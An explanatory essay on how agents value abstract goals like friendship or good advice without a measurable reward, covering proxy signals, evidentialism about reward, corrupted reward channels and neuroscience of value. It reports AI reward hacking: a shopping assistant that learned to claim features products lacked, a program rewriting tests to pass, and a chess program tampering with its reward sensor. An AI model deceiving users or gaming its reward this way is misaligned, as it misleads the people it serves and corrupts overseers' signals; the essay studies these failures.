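# Valuing Abstract and Social Goals Without a Ground-Truth Reward: Proxy Signals, Calibration and Self-Serving Valuation

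## Goals whose payoff cannot be measured

In neuroscience, economics and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as an animal, a person, a company or a computer program. Some goals have a result that anyone can check. A chess program wins or loses, and a thirsty rat finds water or doesn't. Other goals, such as being a good friend, giving sound advice or acting justly, have no such result. An agent that pursues one of them has to learn from an observable substitute, which may be a poor guide. People have always had this problem, and it is now an engineering problem too, because companies train AI models to pursue such goals.

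A woman wants to be a good friend to a man who has just lost his job. She can listen, lend him money, or tell him he was right or wrong to argue with his manager. She wants his life to go better because she is in it. Similarly, a company might want to turn a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing, into a good adviser on health, work and relationships, so that the people who ask end up better off. The outcome that a goal is meant to serve is its *target*. Neither the woman nor the company can measure the target directly.

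### Late, hidden and disputed

If advice helps, the benefit comes long after the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models, and followed up two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they rated it about one point higher out of five for making them feel better than people who had ignored it. The hobby group showed the same one-point difference between those who followed the chatbot's suggestions and those who didn't, so the difference does not by itself show that discussing a personal problem helped. Compared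 with the hobby group, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being straight after the chat and no difference by the follow-up.

The trial doesn't show that the advice was worthless, because one chat is very little advice and three weeks is a short time for career advice to have an effect. Even this limited result, an average across two thousand people, required random assignment, a control group and weeks of waiting. A company that scores a single answer a second after the model has written it has none of these.

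The woman's trouble is mostly that she needs to know what someone else thinks. Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016), in *Are You Your Friends' Friend?*, asked 84 students on one course to score each other from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), and to guess the scores they would get back. When students named someone as a friend, they expected the other to do the same in 94% of cases, but only 53% of the friendships were mutual. In five other surveys, the share ranged from 34% to 53%. The students seem to have based their guesses largely on their own feelings, since the guesses had a correlation of 0.95 with the scores they gave, while the scores that the two people in a friendship gave each other had a correlation of only 0.36.

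She can't fix this by always assuming that he likes her less than she thinks. *Who Will Be My Friend?*, a paper on how preschoolers choose their friends, reviews research on a "liking gap" in which people who have just met briefly tend to underestimate how much the other person liked them.

Someone who honestly tells a friend how much she helped may be wrong. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014), 115 people, mostly students, wrote for fifteen minutes about something stressful. Some then got a reply that supposedly came from another participant. People rated the comforting reply well, but it lowered distress no more than getting no reply. A reply that treated the event as something to learn from did lower distress, but only in people who had been writing about their emotions. Each reply was a single scripted message from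 a supposed stranger, and distress was measured soon afterwards, so the findings may not apply to friendships.

Help sometimes works best when the recipient doesn't notice it. The review *Visible and Invisible Social Support* reports that help can backfire when the recipient recognises it as help, and that indirect help can avoid this harm by going unrecognised. *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, a study of daily reports from 67 cohabiting couples, found benefits from both noticed and unnoticed support, and attributed them to support that responds to what the person needs. In both accounts, unnoticed help can do good but earns no thanks, so a friend who learns only from thanks will learn nothing from some of the best things she does.

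People also disagree about what counts as doing well. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three AI advisers, one that affirmed their views, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming adviser, more often saying that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging adviser more often said that it gave the most objective advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) also found that people's preferred kind of AI adviser varied with their well-being and their trust in AI.

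In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) take the position that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that hands down moral verdicts risks disempowering them, however well-intentioned it is. Yet many users in those conversations asked for such verdicts ("am I wrong"). Waiting longer would reveal what came of the advice, and perfect mind-reading would reveal what a friend felt, but neither would settle whether an assistant that gives verdicts is a better adviser than one that doesn't.

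### Learning from a reward

*Reinforcement learning* is the standard account of how an agent learns without being told the right action. The agent observes its situation, called its *state*, acts, and then receives a *reward signal*, which is a single number or, in an animal, a sensation that plays the same role. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Many agents also have a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state. This prediction is the *value estimate*, written V(s) for a state s.

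The critic learns from its mistakes. After each step it compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the old state, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the *prediction error*. A positive δ means things went better than expected, so the critic raises V(s) by a fraction of δ and the policy becomes more likely to choose the action just taken. A negative δ has the opposite effects.

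For example, the friend might assign a value of 5 to the state of sitting with the man after his bad news. She offers to help with his job applications, he thanks her (r = 1), and they start making plans together, a state she values at 6. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate for the first state rises from 5 to 5.14, and she becomes a little more likely to offer similar help again.

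Now suppose that he felt managed and stops returning her calls, a state worth 2 to her, with no reward on the way. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2, and her estimate for "making plans together" falls to 5.58. This correction affects the first state only when she is next in that position, where the same thanks will produce an error of about 0.88 instead of the 1.26 it would have produced without the silence. A learner of this kind can therefore cope with delay, but only slowly, and only if the late event reaches it. Had he kept answering the phone out of politeness, nothing would have been corrected, because the formula has no term for the target.

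A language model learns from reward in much the same way. It starts out able to continue text. During training it samples several answers to a question, something scores them, and a small adjustment to the model makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. If four answers score 3, 4, 4 and 5, the model shifts towards the 5 and away from the 3. Over many thousands of questions, these adjustments change how it tends to answer. Some methods train a critic alongside the model to predict the score, while others compare each answer's score with the average of its batch, as in this example.

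*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of scores. People can compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Another AI model can compare the answers instead. In mathematics and programming, a checker can test whether the final answer is right. No checker exists for good advice, so the adviser has to rely on some version of the first two.

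### The reward paradox

All of this assumes that the reward is given. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield ask what supplies it. A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in score through an input that carries nothing else. An animal gets tastes, sounds and warmth through its ordinary senses, and none of these is labelled as reward, so the value of a thing must be "inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world". Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox, because a theory of learning from external rewards has to explain creatures that receive none.

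The obvious reply is that evolution wrote the reward function, by wiring brains to treat sugar as good and pain as bad. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue, which have dedicated circuits. They doubt that it stretches much further. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less to a committed vegetarian. One can rescue the theory for hunger by counting the state of the body as part of the environment, but it is odd to say that of a moral conviction. (Their own proposal is that brains compute reward as progress towards goals.)

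*Reward Function Design*, an essay on what rewards to give future AI systems, gives evolution a larger role and argues that humans have innate social drives, including one for approval. In its own example, though, someone puzzles over an important person's remark for an hour, realises that it was a compliment, and feels rewarded at that moment. The reward comes an hour after the sound, so the innate drive is responding to what the person believes. Even on this view, then, the friend's reward depends on how she reads the man.

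Like the Ms. Pac-Man program, the adviser receives a numerical reward during training. But people have to decide which advice to reward, and they face the same problem as the friend.

### Target, signal and estimate

Three things that everyday talk runs together under "value" therefore need separate names.

| | The friend | The adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Target | His life goes better | The people who ask end up better off |
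| Reward signal | The pleasure of his thanks and warmth | The score an answer gets in training |
| Value estimate | Her sense of how a visit or a remark will turn out | The critic's forecast of the score |

The signal can diverge from the target. In the friend's case, people liked comforting replies that left them just as distressed. For the adviser, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) set up a case where the target, unusually, could be measured. It trained small language models as shopping assistants that knew each product's features, while the shopper knew only what they needed, such as a television with 8K resolution. One assistant learned from ratings given at the end of the chat, with a larger language model standing in for human raters during training. As training went on, its satisfaction ratings rose and the shoppers' real gains fell, as it learned to claim features that the products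 lacked.

Liang and colleagues then ran a test with 200 people. Users rated this assistant 3.74 out of 5 on the spot, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and 64% regretted the decision. Its customers averaged −0.16 on a scale where a wrong purchase counts as −1 and buying nothing as 0, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. A second assistant, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, got almost the same immediate rating, 3.69, but its customers averaged 0.43. These are small models in an artificial shop, and the exact figures won't carry over to advice about a marriage, but immediate ratings could fail in the same way there.

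Real use gives weaker evidence of the same gap. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations flagged as potentially disempowering got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might also reflect a robust wish to defer, in which case the users got what they wanted.

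Ratings can also change for reasons that have little to do with the advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily chats about relationships and found that repeated exposure affected how useful the AI seemed more than tailoring it to the person did. In an experiment on charitable giving in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donations were the same with either, or with no adviser.

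The estimate can also differ from the signal. An agent considering a plan hasn't received the reward yet, so it has to rely on its critic's estimate. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would feel good, so the signal would be high, but they never try it because their estimate of the plan is low. The friend may likewise decide not to tell a soothing lie that would certainly earn her thanks, because earlier lies ended badly. In both cases the estimate is closer to the target than the signal is, but it can also be further away. If she grew up among people who showed affection by teasing, she may expect teasing to go well with a man who hates it. An adviser trained on career questions, where confident answers scored highly, may have a critic that predicts a high score for a confident guess about a drug dose, although any judge would mark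 it down.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, such as thanks, star ratings or a judge's score. Wang and colleagues write the true objective as r\*(x, y), for an answer y to a question x, and the proxy as r̃(x, y). The proxy is misspecified when r̃ ranks some answer above one that is better by r\*. Any proxy for friendship or good advice will misrank some answers, but a few misrankings may do little harm as long as nobody is looking for them.

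Training favors whatever raises the proxy, including behavior that does not help the target or that harms it, which is called *reward hacking*. Some papers use a stricter definition, under which pursuing the proxy must lower performance on the true objective, and the shopping assistant meets that one too. The essay's examples are a boat in a racing game that gets a high score in a way its designers never wanted, and a program that is rewarded for passing tests and rewrites them so that they always pass. Neither requires any intent to cheat, because training makes an answer more likely when it scores well. The friend can learn to reward hack in the same way, agreeing with the man a little more each week because he responds warmly to agreement.

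Wang and colleagues list "goal misgeneralization" among the terms close to reward hacking, whereas *Reward Function Design* reserves it for the gap between signal and estimate. The narrower usage is more helpful because the two faults need different repairs. A better scoring rule can stop a model from being rewarded for flattery, but it won't by itself correct a critic's errors on kinds of questions that were absent from its training.

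## Reward signals as evidence about a hidden target

A critic's estimate can be wrong only relative to some standard. In textbook reinforcement learning, V(s) is correct if it matches the reward still to come. By that standard, a friend who expects warm thanks for a soothing lie, and gets them, has valued the lie correctly. Anyone who thinks she overvalued it has to explain what her estimate should have matched instead.

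Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, traces the difficulty to two demands on reward. Reward has to drive learning, so in an animal it should be something simple that the brain can produce without learning. It also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. The taste of sugar could drive learning, but it is a poor candidate for a person's ultimate goal. A friend's recovery is a better candidate, but no brain can register it directly.

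### Innate signals or acquired goals

*Nativism* identifies reward with the innate signal. On this view, rich food, sex and injury trigger reward signals from birth, and everything else gets its value by predicting those signals. A mouse that hears a sound before it finds cheese comes to value the sound, and people value banknotes for the same reason. De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher who rejects the view, finds it implicit in much of neuroscience.

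Nativism implies that people pursue love and science only as means to more of the reward signal, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. But de Font-Reaulx points out that people regard compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem and can resist it when they stop to think.

Ainslie (2024) defends a position close to nativism. Natural selection is slow, so goals have to rest on patterns of reward, and the rewards of addictions differ from those of sensible choices only in their time course. On this account, scrolling could be a mistake because its rewards don't last. But the account gives no reason to object to a soothing lie that the man never detects, since its rewards might last for years.

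The *goal-based view* defines reward as the satisfaction of goals the agent has acquired. In the version Juechems and Summerfield propose, the brain tracks the agent's current and desired positions on several scales, such as hunger, financial stability and moral worth. The reward for a step is the distance to the desired position before the step minus the distance after it. A friend whose goal is for the man to find work gets a reward of 1 when he moves from four steps away to three, even if his success is not a means to anything else she wants.

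This leaves the origin of the goals unexplained. In standard reinforcement learning, agents choose goals for the reward they expect. If reward is progress towards goals, that explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this. They mention the influence of friends and advertising, and the possibility that simple needs give rise to more complex goals, but write that "we do not know how goals are computed".

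Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that it lost its value. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, which had become an end in itself. People can also acquire ends by imitating others.

An agent can acquire a new end through a process that needs only innate rewards to start. But the rats were working for a sign of something they no longer wanted, and the goal-based view gives us no reason to call that a mistake.

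### Reward as evidence

In De Font-Reaulx's alternative, *evidentialism*, the agent learns from the innate signal but pursues a hidden quantity, *basic value*, about which the signal is evidence. Vision works in a similar way, with the brain using light on the retina as evidence of how far away an object is. Other evidence can change a valuation too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

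This avoids the circle because the agent never acquires a new ultimate goal and only revises its estimate of what has basic value. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation on motivation, *The Pursuit of Value*, compares value to weight because an agent estimates what an option is worth rather than deciding it. The essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning, in which behavior adapts to the environment, from learning *about* something, which requires an internal representation of it. Evidentialism requires an agent that learns about value in this second sense.

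In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never sees θ. After each step it receives an observation o and updates its belief b(θ) by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

The agent's value estimate is then an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the agent's model of its evidence is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its belief settles on the true θ.

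The brain doesn't have to do this calculation. An ordinary critic can put o where the reward used to be, so that the prediction error becomes o + γV(s′) − V(s). For a critic that keeps a separate estimate for every state, these estimates approach the correct ones as long as the signal is unbiased:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

The signal can be noisy, but its average has to be right. Textbook reinforcement learning is the special case in which o always equals basic value.

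De Font-Reaulx illustrates failure with an agent whose target is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Suppose a pastry is worth −0.2 to a woman's health, but its sweetness produces a signal of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later consequences to consider, her estimate of its value rises from 0 to 0.09 after one pastry, to 0.171 after two, and to about 0.895 after fifty. By then her prediction errors are close to zero, so her estimate barely changes. Differences in sweetness between pastries would average out, but the gap between 0.9 and −0.2 would remain.

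Bayesian reasoning doesn't help if she misunderstands the signal. Say she starts with even odds that pastries are good for her, and believes that a wholesome pastry tastes sweet 80% of the time and an unwholesome one 20% of the time. Each sweet pastry multiplies the odds by four, so after five she puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 that they are good for her. If she knew that both kinds were equally sweet, the odds would stay even, and she would need evidence other than taste, such as a label or a blood test, to decide whether to eat pastries.

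A friend who is thanked for giving comfort can be misled in the same way. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned minds to interpret these signals so as to steer people towards what is good for them. Even if it has, the tuning is imperfect, as the appeal of sugar shows, and no similar process has tuned the scores that a company uses to train an adviser.

### What basic value is

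All of this assumes that θ has a true value. De Font-Reaulx denies that this implies a commitment to objective values, which many philosophers reject, and defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. For example, if Kurt does whatever he thinks is holiest, a psychologist could explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's valuations accurate as a separate question.

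The reply works as psychology but doesn't provide a standard of correctness. If nothing is holy, none of Kurt's feelings can be an unbiased signal of holiness, and there is no true θ for his beliefs to settle on. The friend is in a better position because there is a fact about whether the man finds work and sleeps at night, so she can be wrong about it. It is less clear that there is a fact about whether a good adviser should give moral verdicts.

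AI researchers often avoid the question of what the target is by stipulating an answer. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment as the expected difference between the utility function the agent tries to maximise and the human designer's utility function. This definition makes the designer's preferences the target, even if they are bad.

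### Whether such an agent would deceive itself

*Wireheading* means altering one's own reward signal, goals or inputs to register success without achieving it. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't do this, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about what it cares about. It would discount the manufactured signal, much as people discount an optical illusion once they know the cause.

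The argument requires an agent that tracks where its signals come from. A critic that learns only from prediction errors doesn't do this, so if pressing a button delivers o = 1, the critic learns that pressing it is worth 1. The button's signal is biased, so the convergence result no longer applies.

An agent with explicit beliefs about value can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that is uncertain what its designers want. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to losing being worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It can also make its reward sensor always read 1. If it does this and loses, it will observe a reward of 1 in a lost position and infer that losing is certainly good.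 It therefore gives this plan a value of 1 and chooses to lose.

The program wrongly treats the jammed sensor as if it still worked. If it allowed for the jam, the reward would give it no information and its odds would stay at two to one. Losing would then be worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, which is worse than the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter think an agent with a correct model of how its sensors can change would probably not wirehead, but they fear such a model will usually be too hard to specify. De Font-Reaulx's claim therefore holds for an agent that already understands how it could deceive itself.

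### Corrupted rewards

An agent may know that its rewards are sometimes wrong without knowing where. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward of a state, Ṙ(s), from the observed reward, R̂(s), both between 0 and 1. A corruption function C links the two:

R̂(s) = C<sub>s</sub>(Ṙ(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that observes maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. In the shower, the corruption function C maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1. The same notation covers badly chosen rewards, hijacked sensors and misread instructions.

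They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds that might be real. They prove in a "no free lunch" theorem that if the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any kind of corruption, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

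The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state with true reward Ṙ(s) in one world has true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both and therefore behaves the same way. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the original world would collect 90 and the worst would collect 10. An agent that collects G there has a regret of 90 − G. In the mirror world it collects 100 − G and the best policy collects 90, so its regret is G − 10. The two regrets add up to 80, so any agent has a regret of at least 40 in one of the worlds.

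The robot therefore can't learn from observed reward, however much it collects, whether the shower is good and baking cakes bad, or the other way round. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, observed reward need not have any connection to true reward. An agent has to start with some assumption about how its signal can be wrong.

A stronger result from Everitt and colleagues shows that an agent can do badly even if it can reach and stay in any state, good states are plentiful, and only two states have corrupt rewards. They consider an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward, which is essentially what evidentialism recommends. After exploring every state, it settles in the one that seems best. But there may be another world that looks identical to the agent, in which this state is really the worst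 and the one that looked worst is really the best. If ten states might be corrupt, the agent could collect 0.1 per step forever when it could have had 1. An agent that simply maximises observed reward can do equally badly. The result shows that such a world is possible, not that it is likely, so it limits what can be guaranteed more than it predicts what will happen.

### Evidence from outside the state

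In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor and produces a high reading, the robot gets no evidence from other states that the reading is wrong. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem becomes solvable with *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

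Suppose the robot has two rooms, each truly worth 0 or 1, and knows that at most one of them corrupts its readings. It reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both readings may be right, or the shower's may be false and both rooms worth 0, or the kitchen's may be false and both rooms worth 1. Now suppose each room gives the robot readings for both rooms. If it gets "kitchen 0, shower 1" in both places, the readings must be right, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

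If the two sets of readings disagreed, the robot couldn't tell which was correct. A general guarantee with up to q corrupt states requires that the agent can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places (at least five if two states are corrupt), so that the majority is always right. The agent then learns the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step falls to zero.

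A friend can do something similar by asking the man a month later how the conversation went, or by asking his sister. The better of Liang and colleagues' two shopping assistants also learned from hindsight. Extra sources help only if they make different mistakes. If the man and all his relatives believe that comfort always helps, asking more of them only makes the error look better supported. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, and Everitt and colleagues say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

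### Human behavior as evidence

People's choices also provide evidence about the value of the states they lead to. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward that θ assigns to their actions, but only the human knows θ. The robot tries to satisfy the human's preferences without adopting them, so when it sees someone making coffee, it learns to fetch coffee for them rather than to want coffee itself.

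In their example, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more to the human (1.02) than one of each (1.00). But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later, so the human does better by teaching the robot than by making the most valuable items at the start.

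Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences and an algorithm in place of the human. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. It did best when it assumed that its teacher would make some mistakes. Assuming a perfect teacher worked less well because many different preferences fitted the same path, and the robot learned nothing when it assumed the teacher behaved randomly.

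The method assumes that both players start with the same beliefs about which preferences are likely, and the ideal solution also requires them to agree on a strategy in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program a human to follow such a strategy. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is trying to teach it. A literal robot, which takes behavior at face value, does better with a human who is teaching than a robot that expects teaching does with a human who isn't. A designer who doesn't know how people will behave therefore has some reason to choose the literal robot.

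For friendship and advice, the biggest assumption is that the human knows θ. A man who asks whether he was wrong to argue with his manager may be asking because he doesn't know what he ought to want.

### Restricting what the agent may do

Everitt and Hutter propose *value reinforcement learning* as the remedy for their chess program. It keeps reward as evidence but restricts the agent's actions. Before acting, the agent predicts its reward twice, once from what it knows about its sensors and once from its beliefs about what is valuable. It may act only if the two predictions match. With a jammed sensor in a lost position, the program is certain to see a reward of 1, but its beliefs give that reward only a one-in-three chance, so the rule forbids the plan.

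For the actions that remain, the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u, B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and C(u) is the agent's present belief that u is the true utility function. The reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain from tampering with it. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk: deciding to open the fridge shouldn't convince anyone that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

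The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that the sensors mislead the agent only if it deliberately tampers with them. That assumption fails in friendship, where a man who gives thanks out of politeness misleads his friend without any tampering on her part. Everitt and Hutter also tested the method in a toy world of twenty states. An ordinary agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum, whereas under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors. To give the restricted agent the right starting beliefs, they had to supply two states where they knew the reward was genuine. A company training an adviser would need something equivalent, such as a few conversations in which it knew how much good the advice had done.

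## How brains attach value to abstract goals

No sense organ detects that a friend's life is going better, yet people want this, plan for it and give up their evenings for it. The brain must therefore give the idea enough value to compete with immediate rewards such as food. Neuroscientists have two main proposals for how this happens. In one, a system that estimates future reward, called a critic, learns that the idea predicts reward, much as a mouse learns that a sound predicts cheese. In the other, the brain treats progress towards a goal as rewarding in itself.

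### Value from predicted reward

Seth Herd argues in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that what people call their values may be almost exactly a critic's value estimates. Herd, who has worked on computational models of dopamine, assigns the critic's job to the dopamine system, the amygdala and nearby regions. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release when things go better than expected.

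In a typical experiment, a light comes on three seconds before a mouse gets a food pellet. After training, the light triggers dopamine release and the pellet no longer does, because the mouse expects it. If the pellet follows the light only half the time, each triggers roughly half the full response. Dopamine release should follow this pattern if it signals a prediction error.

The prediction-error formula also applies when the state is a thought instead of a light. Suppose the friend starts out indifferent to honest talks, so that V(honest talk) = 0, but they tend to lead to a closeness that she already values at 5. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the first talk produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate rises to 0.45. After ten talks it is about 2.9, and it eventually settles near 4.5. Whatever reliably leads to an honest talk can then acquire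 value too, up to 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. If her brain groups these occasions under one concept, such as truth, new situations that fit the concept can have value for her as well.

In the strongest version of Herd's hypothesis, when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release. Herd credits the same theory to the neuroscientist Read Montague. In his popular book *Why Choose This Book?* (2006), Montague describes a human superpower, the ability to treat almost anything as a source of reward.

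Herd says the critic has to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that will bring it about. Otherwise, a brain like this could reward itself by daydreaming about freedom. Herd thinks the critic probably learns this distinction easily. Rodents can learn a similar one, that a red light predicts food unless a blue light is also on.

The direct evidence comes mostly from animals making short, easy predictions like the one about the pellet. Herd acknowledges that no direct data show how the critic handles abstract ideas. Some results are consistent with the hypothesis. Scans of people receiving money or social rewards show activity that matches dopamine release. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond when the animals are about to learn how much water they will get, even though knowing won't change the amount.

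### Safety as a learned reward

Safety is a simple example of something valuable that an animal can't sense directly, because avoiding a shock produces no sensation of its own. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained mice to cross a hurdle when a warning signal came on, which stopped the signal and prevented a shock. They recorded from nerve fibres that run from the paraventricular thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. As the mice learned, these fibres began to fire in a burst when the mice reached safety.

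The burst depended on what safety was currently worth. Macdonald and colleagues blocked the mice from crossing with a barrier and stopped giving shocks after the warning. When they removed the barrier, the mice crossed about half as often as before and the burst was smaller. Crossing and the burst both recovered once the shocks returned.

Silencing the fibres just after each successful escape made the mice worse at avoiding shocks. In another version of the task, where mice had to run further and further to avoid a puff of air, silencing made them give up sooner. Macdonald and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model with separate terms for the value of safety and for how fast the mice learned which action to take. In the model, silencing reduced only the value of safety.

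They also traced how the signal reaches the dopamine system. The fibres excite cells that release the chemical acetylcholine, which triggers dopamine release. Training strengthened the connection between the fibres and these cells. The connection was weaker in mice that had received the same warnings and shocks but couldn't prevent the shocks. When Macdonald and colleagues deleted a gene needed for this strengthening, the modelled value of safety fell again, but the speed of learning didn't change.

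This is good evidence that a brain can learn to value an outcome with no taste, sound or warmth. But safety here means that a shock, which is innately harmful, doesn't come a few seconds after the warning. Freedom and justice are not tied as closely to a shock or a meal. Distinguishing value from learning speed also depends on the fitted model, because the mice's behavior shows only that they avoided fewer shocks.

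### Preferences the critic may not explain

A commenter on Herd's essay disagreed that a low value estimate could explain why people refuse an addictive drug. The commenter argued that the critic's estimate for heroin would be high if someone took it, so a preference against it must lie in the policy, which past experience has shaped. Herd replied that someone who thinks ahead to withdrawal, and to stealing for the next dose, gets a very negative estimate for that part of the plan. Someone who doesn't think of these consequences decides based only on the critic's estimate of the high.

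If so, what people value at a given moment depends partly on which consequences come to mind. Herd also accepts that habits can bypass the critic, at least until the action is over, so people's actions don't always reveal what their critic values.

### Reward as progress towards a setpoint

The second proposal, the goal-based view, began as a theory of hunger and thirst. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The desired level of each quantity is its *setpoint*. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its setpoints.

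Juechems and Summerfield, who extend this to acquired goals, write the reward as

R = δ(t) − δ(t+1)

Here δ is the distance to the setpoint, not the prediction error it usually stands for. For example, if a woman's goals are money and friendship, with a setpoint of 10 for each, and she is at 4 for money and 8 for friendship, her distance is √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.32.

| What she gains | New position | New distance | Reward |
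|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of money | (6, 8) | 4.47 | 1.85 |
| Two units of friendship | (4, 10) | 6.00 | 0.32 |
| One unit of each | (5, 9) | 5.10 | 1.23 |

Money is worth more to her because she is shorter of it. Once she has enough money, at (10, 8), two units of friendship are worth 2.00, six times as much as before. Two more units of money would take her past the setpoint and have a reward of −0.83. Real appetites interact similarly. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

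These values depend on how the brain combines the two shortfalls. If it added them (6 + 2 = 8), reducing either one by two units would be worth 2. Juechems and Summerfield leave the rule adjustable and note that under some settings a single goal, such as getting a drug, can dominate all the others.

The positions also drift when nobody acts. Thirst and unpaid debt grow, and a friendship presumably fades without contact. A visit that only restores the friendship is therefore rewarding, even if the two people end up no closer than they were a month earlier.

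An agent that maximises this reward also keeps itself close to its setpoints, as Keramati and Gutkin prove, provided that it discounts later rewards. For separate time steps, the discounted rewards add up to

Σ γ<sup>t</sup>R = δ(0) − (1 − γ) Σ γ<sup>t</sup>δ(t+1)

The starting distance δ(0) is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce the distances that follow. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting distance minus the final one, and the route wouldn't matter. Going from a distance of 4 straight to 0 earns 4. Going from 4 to 6 and then to 0 earns −2 and then 6, which also adds up to 4, even though the detour might have killed the animal. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is still worth 4, but the detour is worth only −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4.

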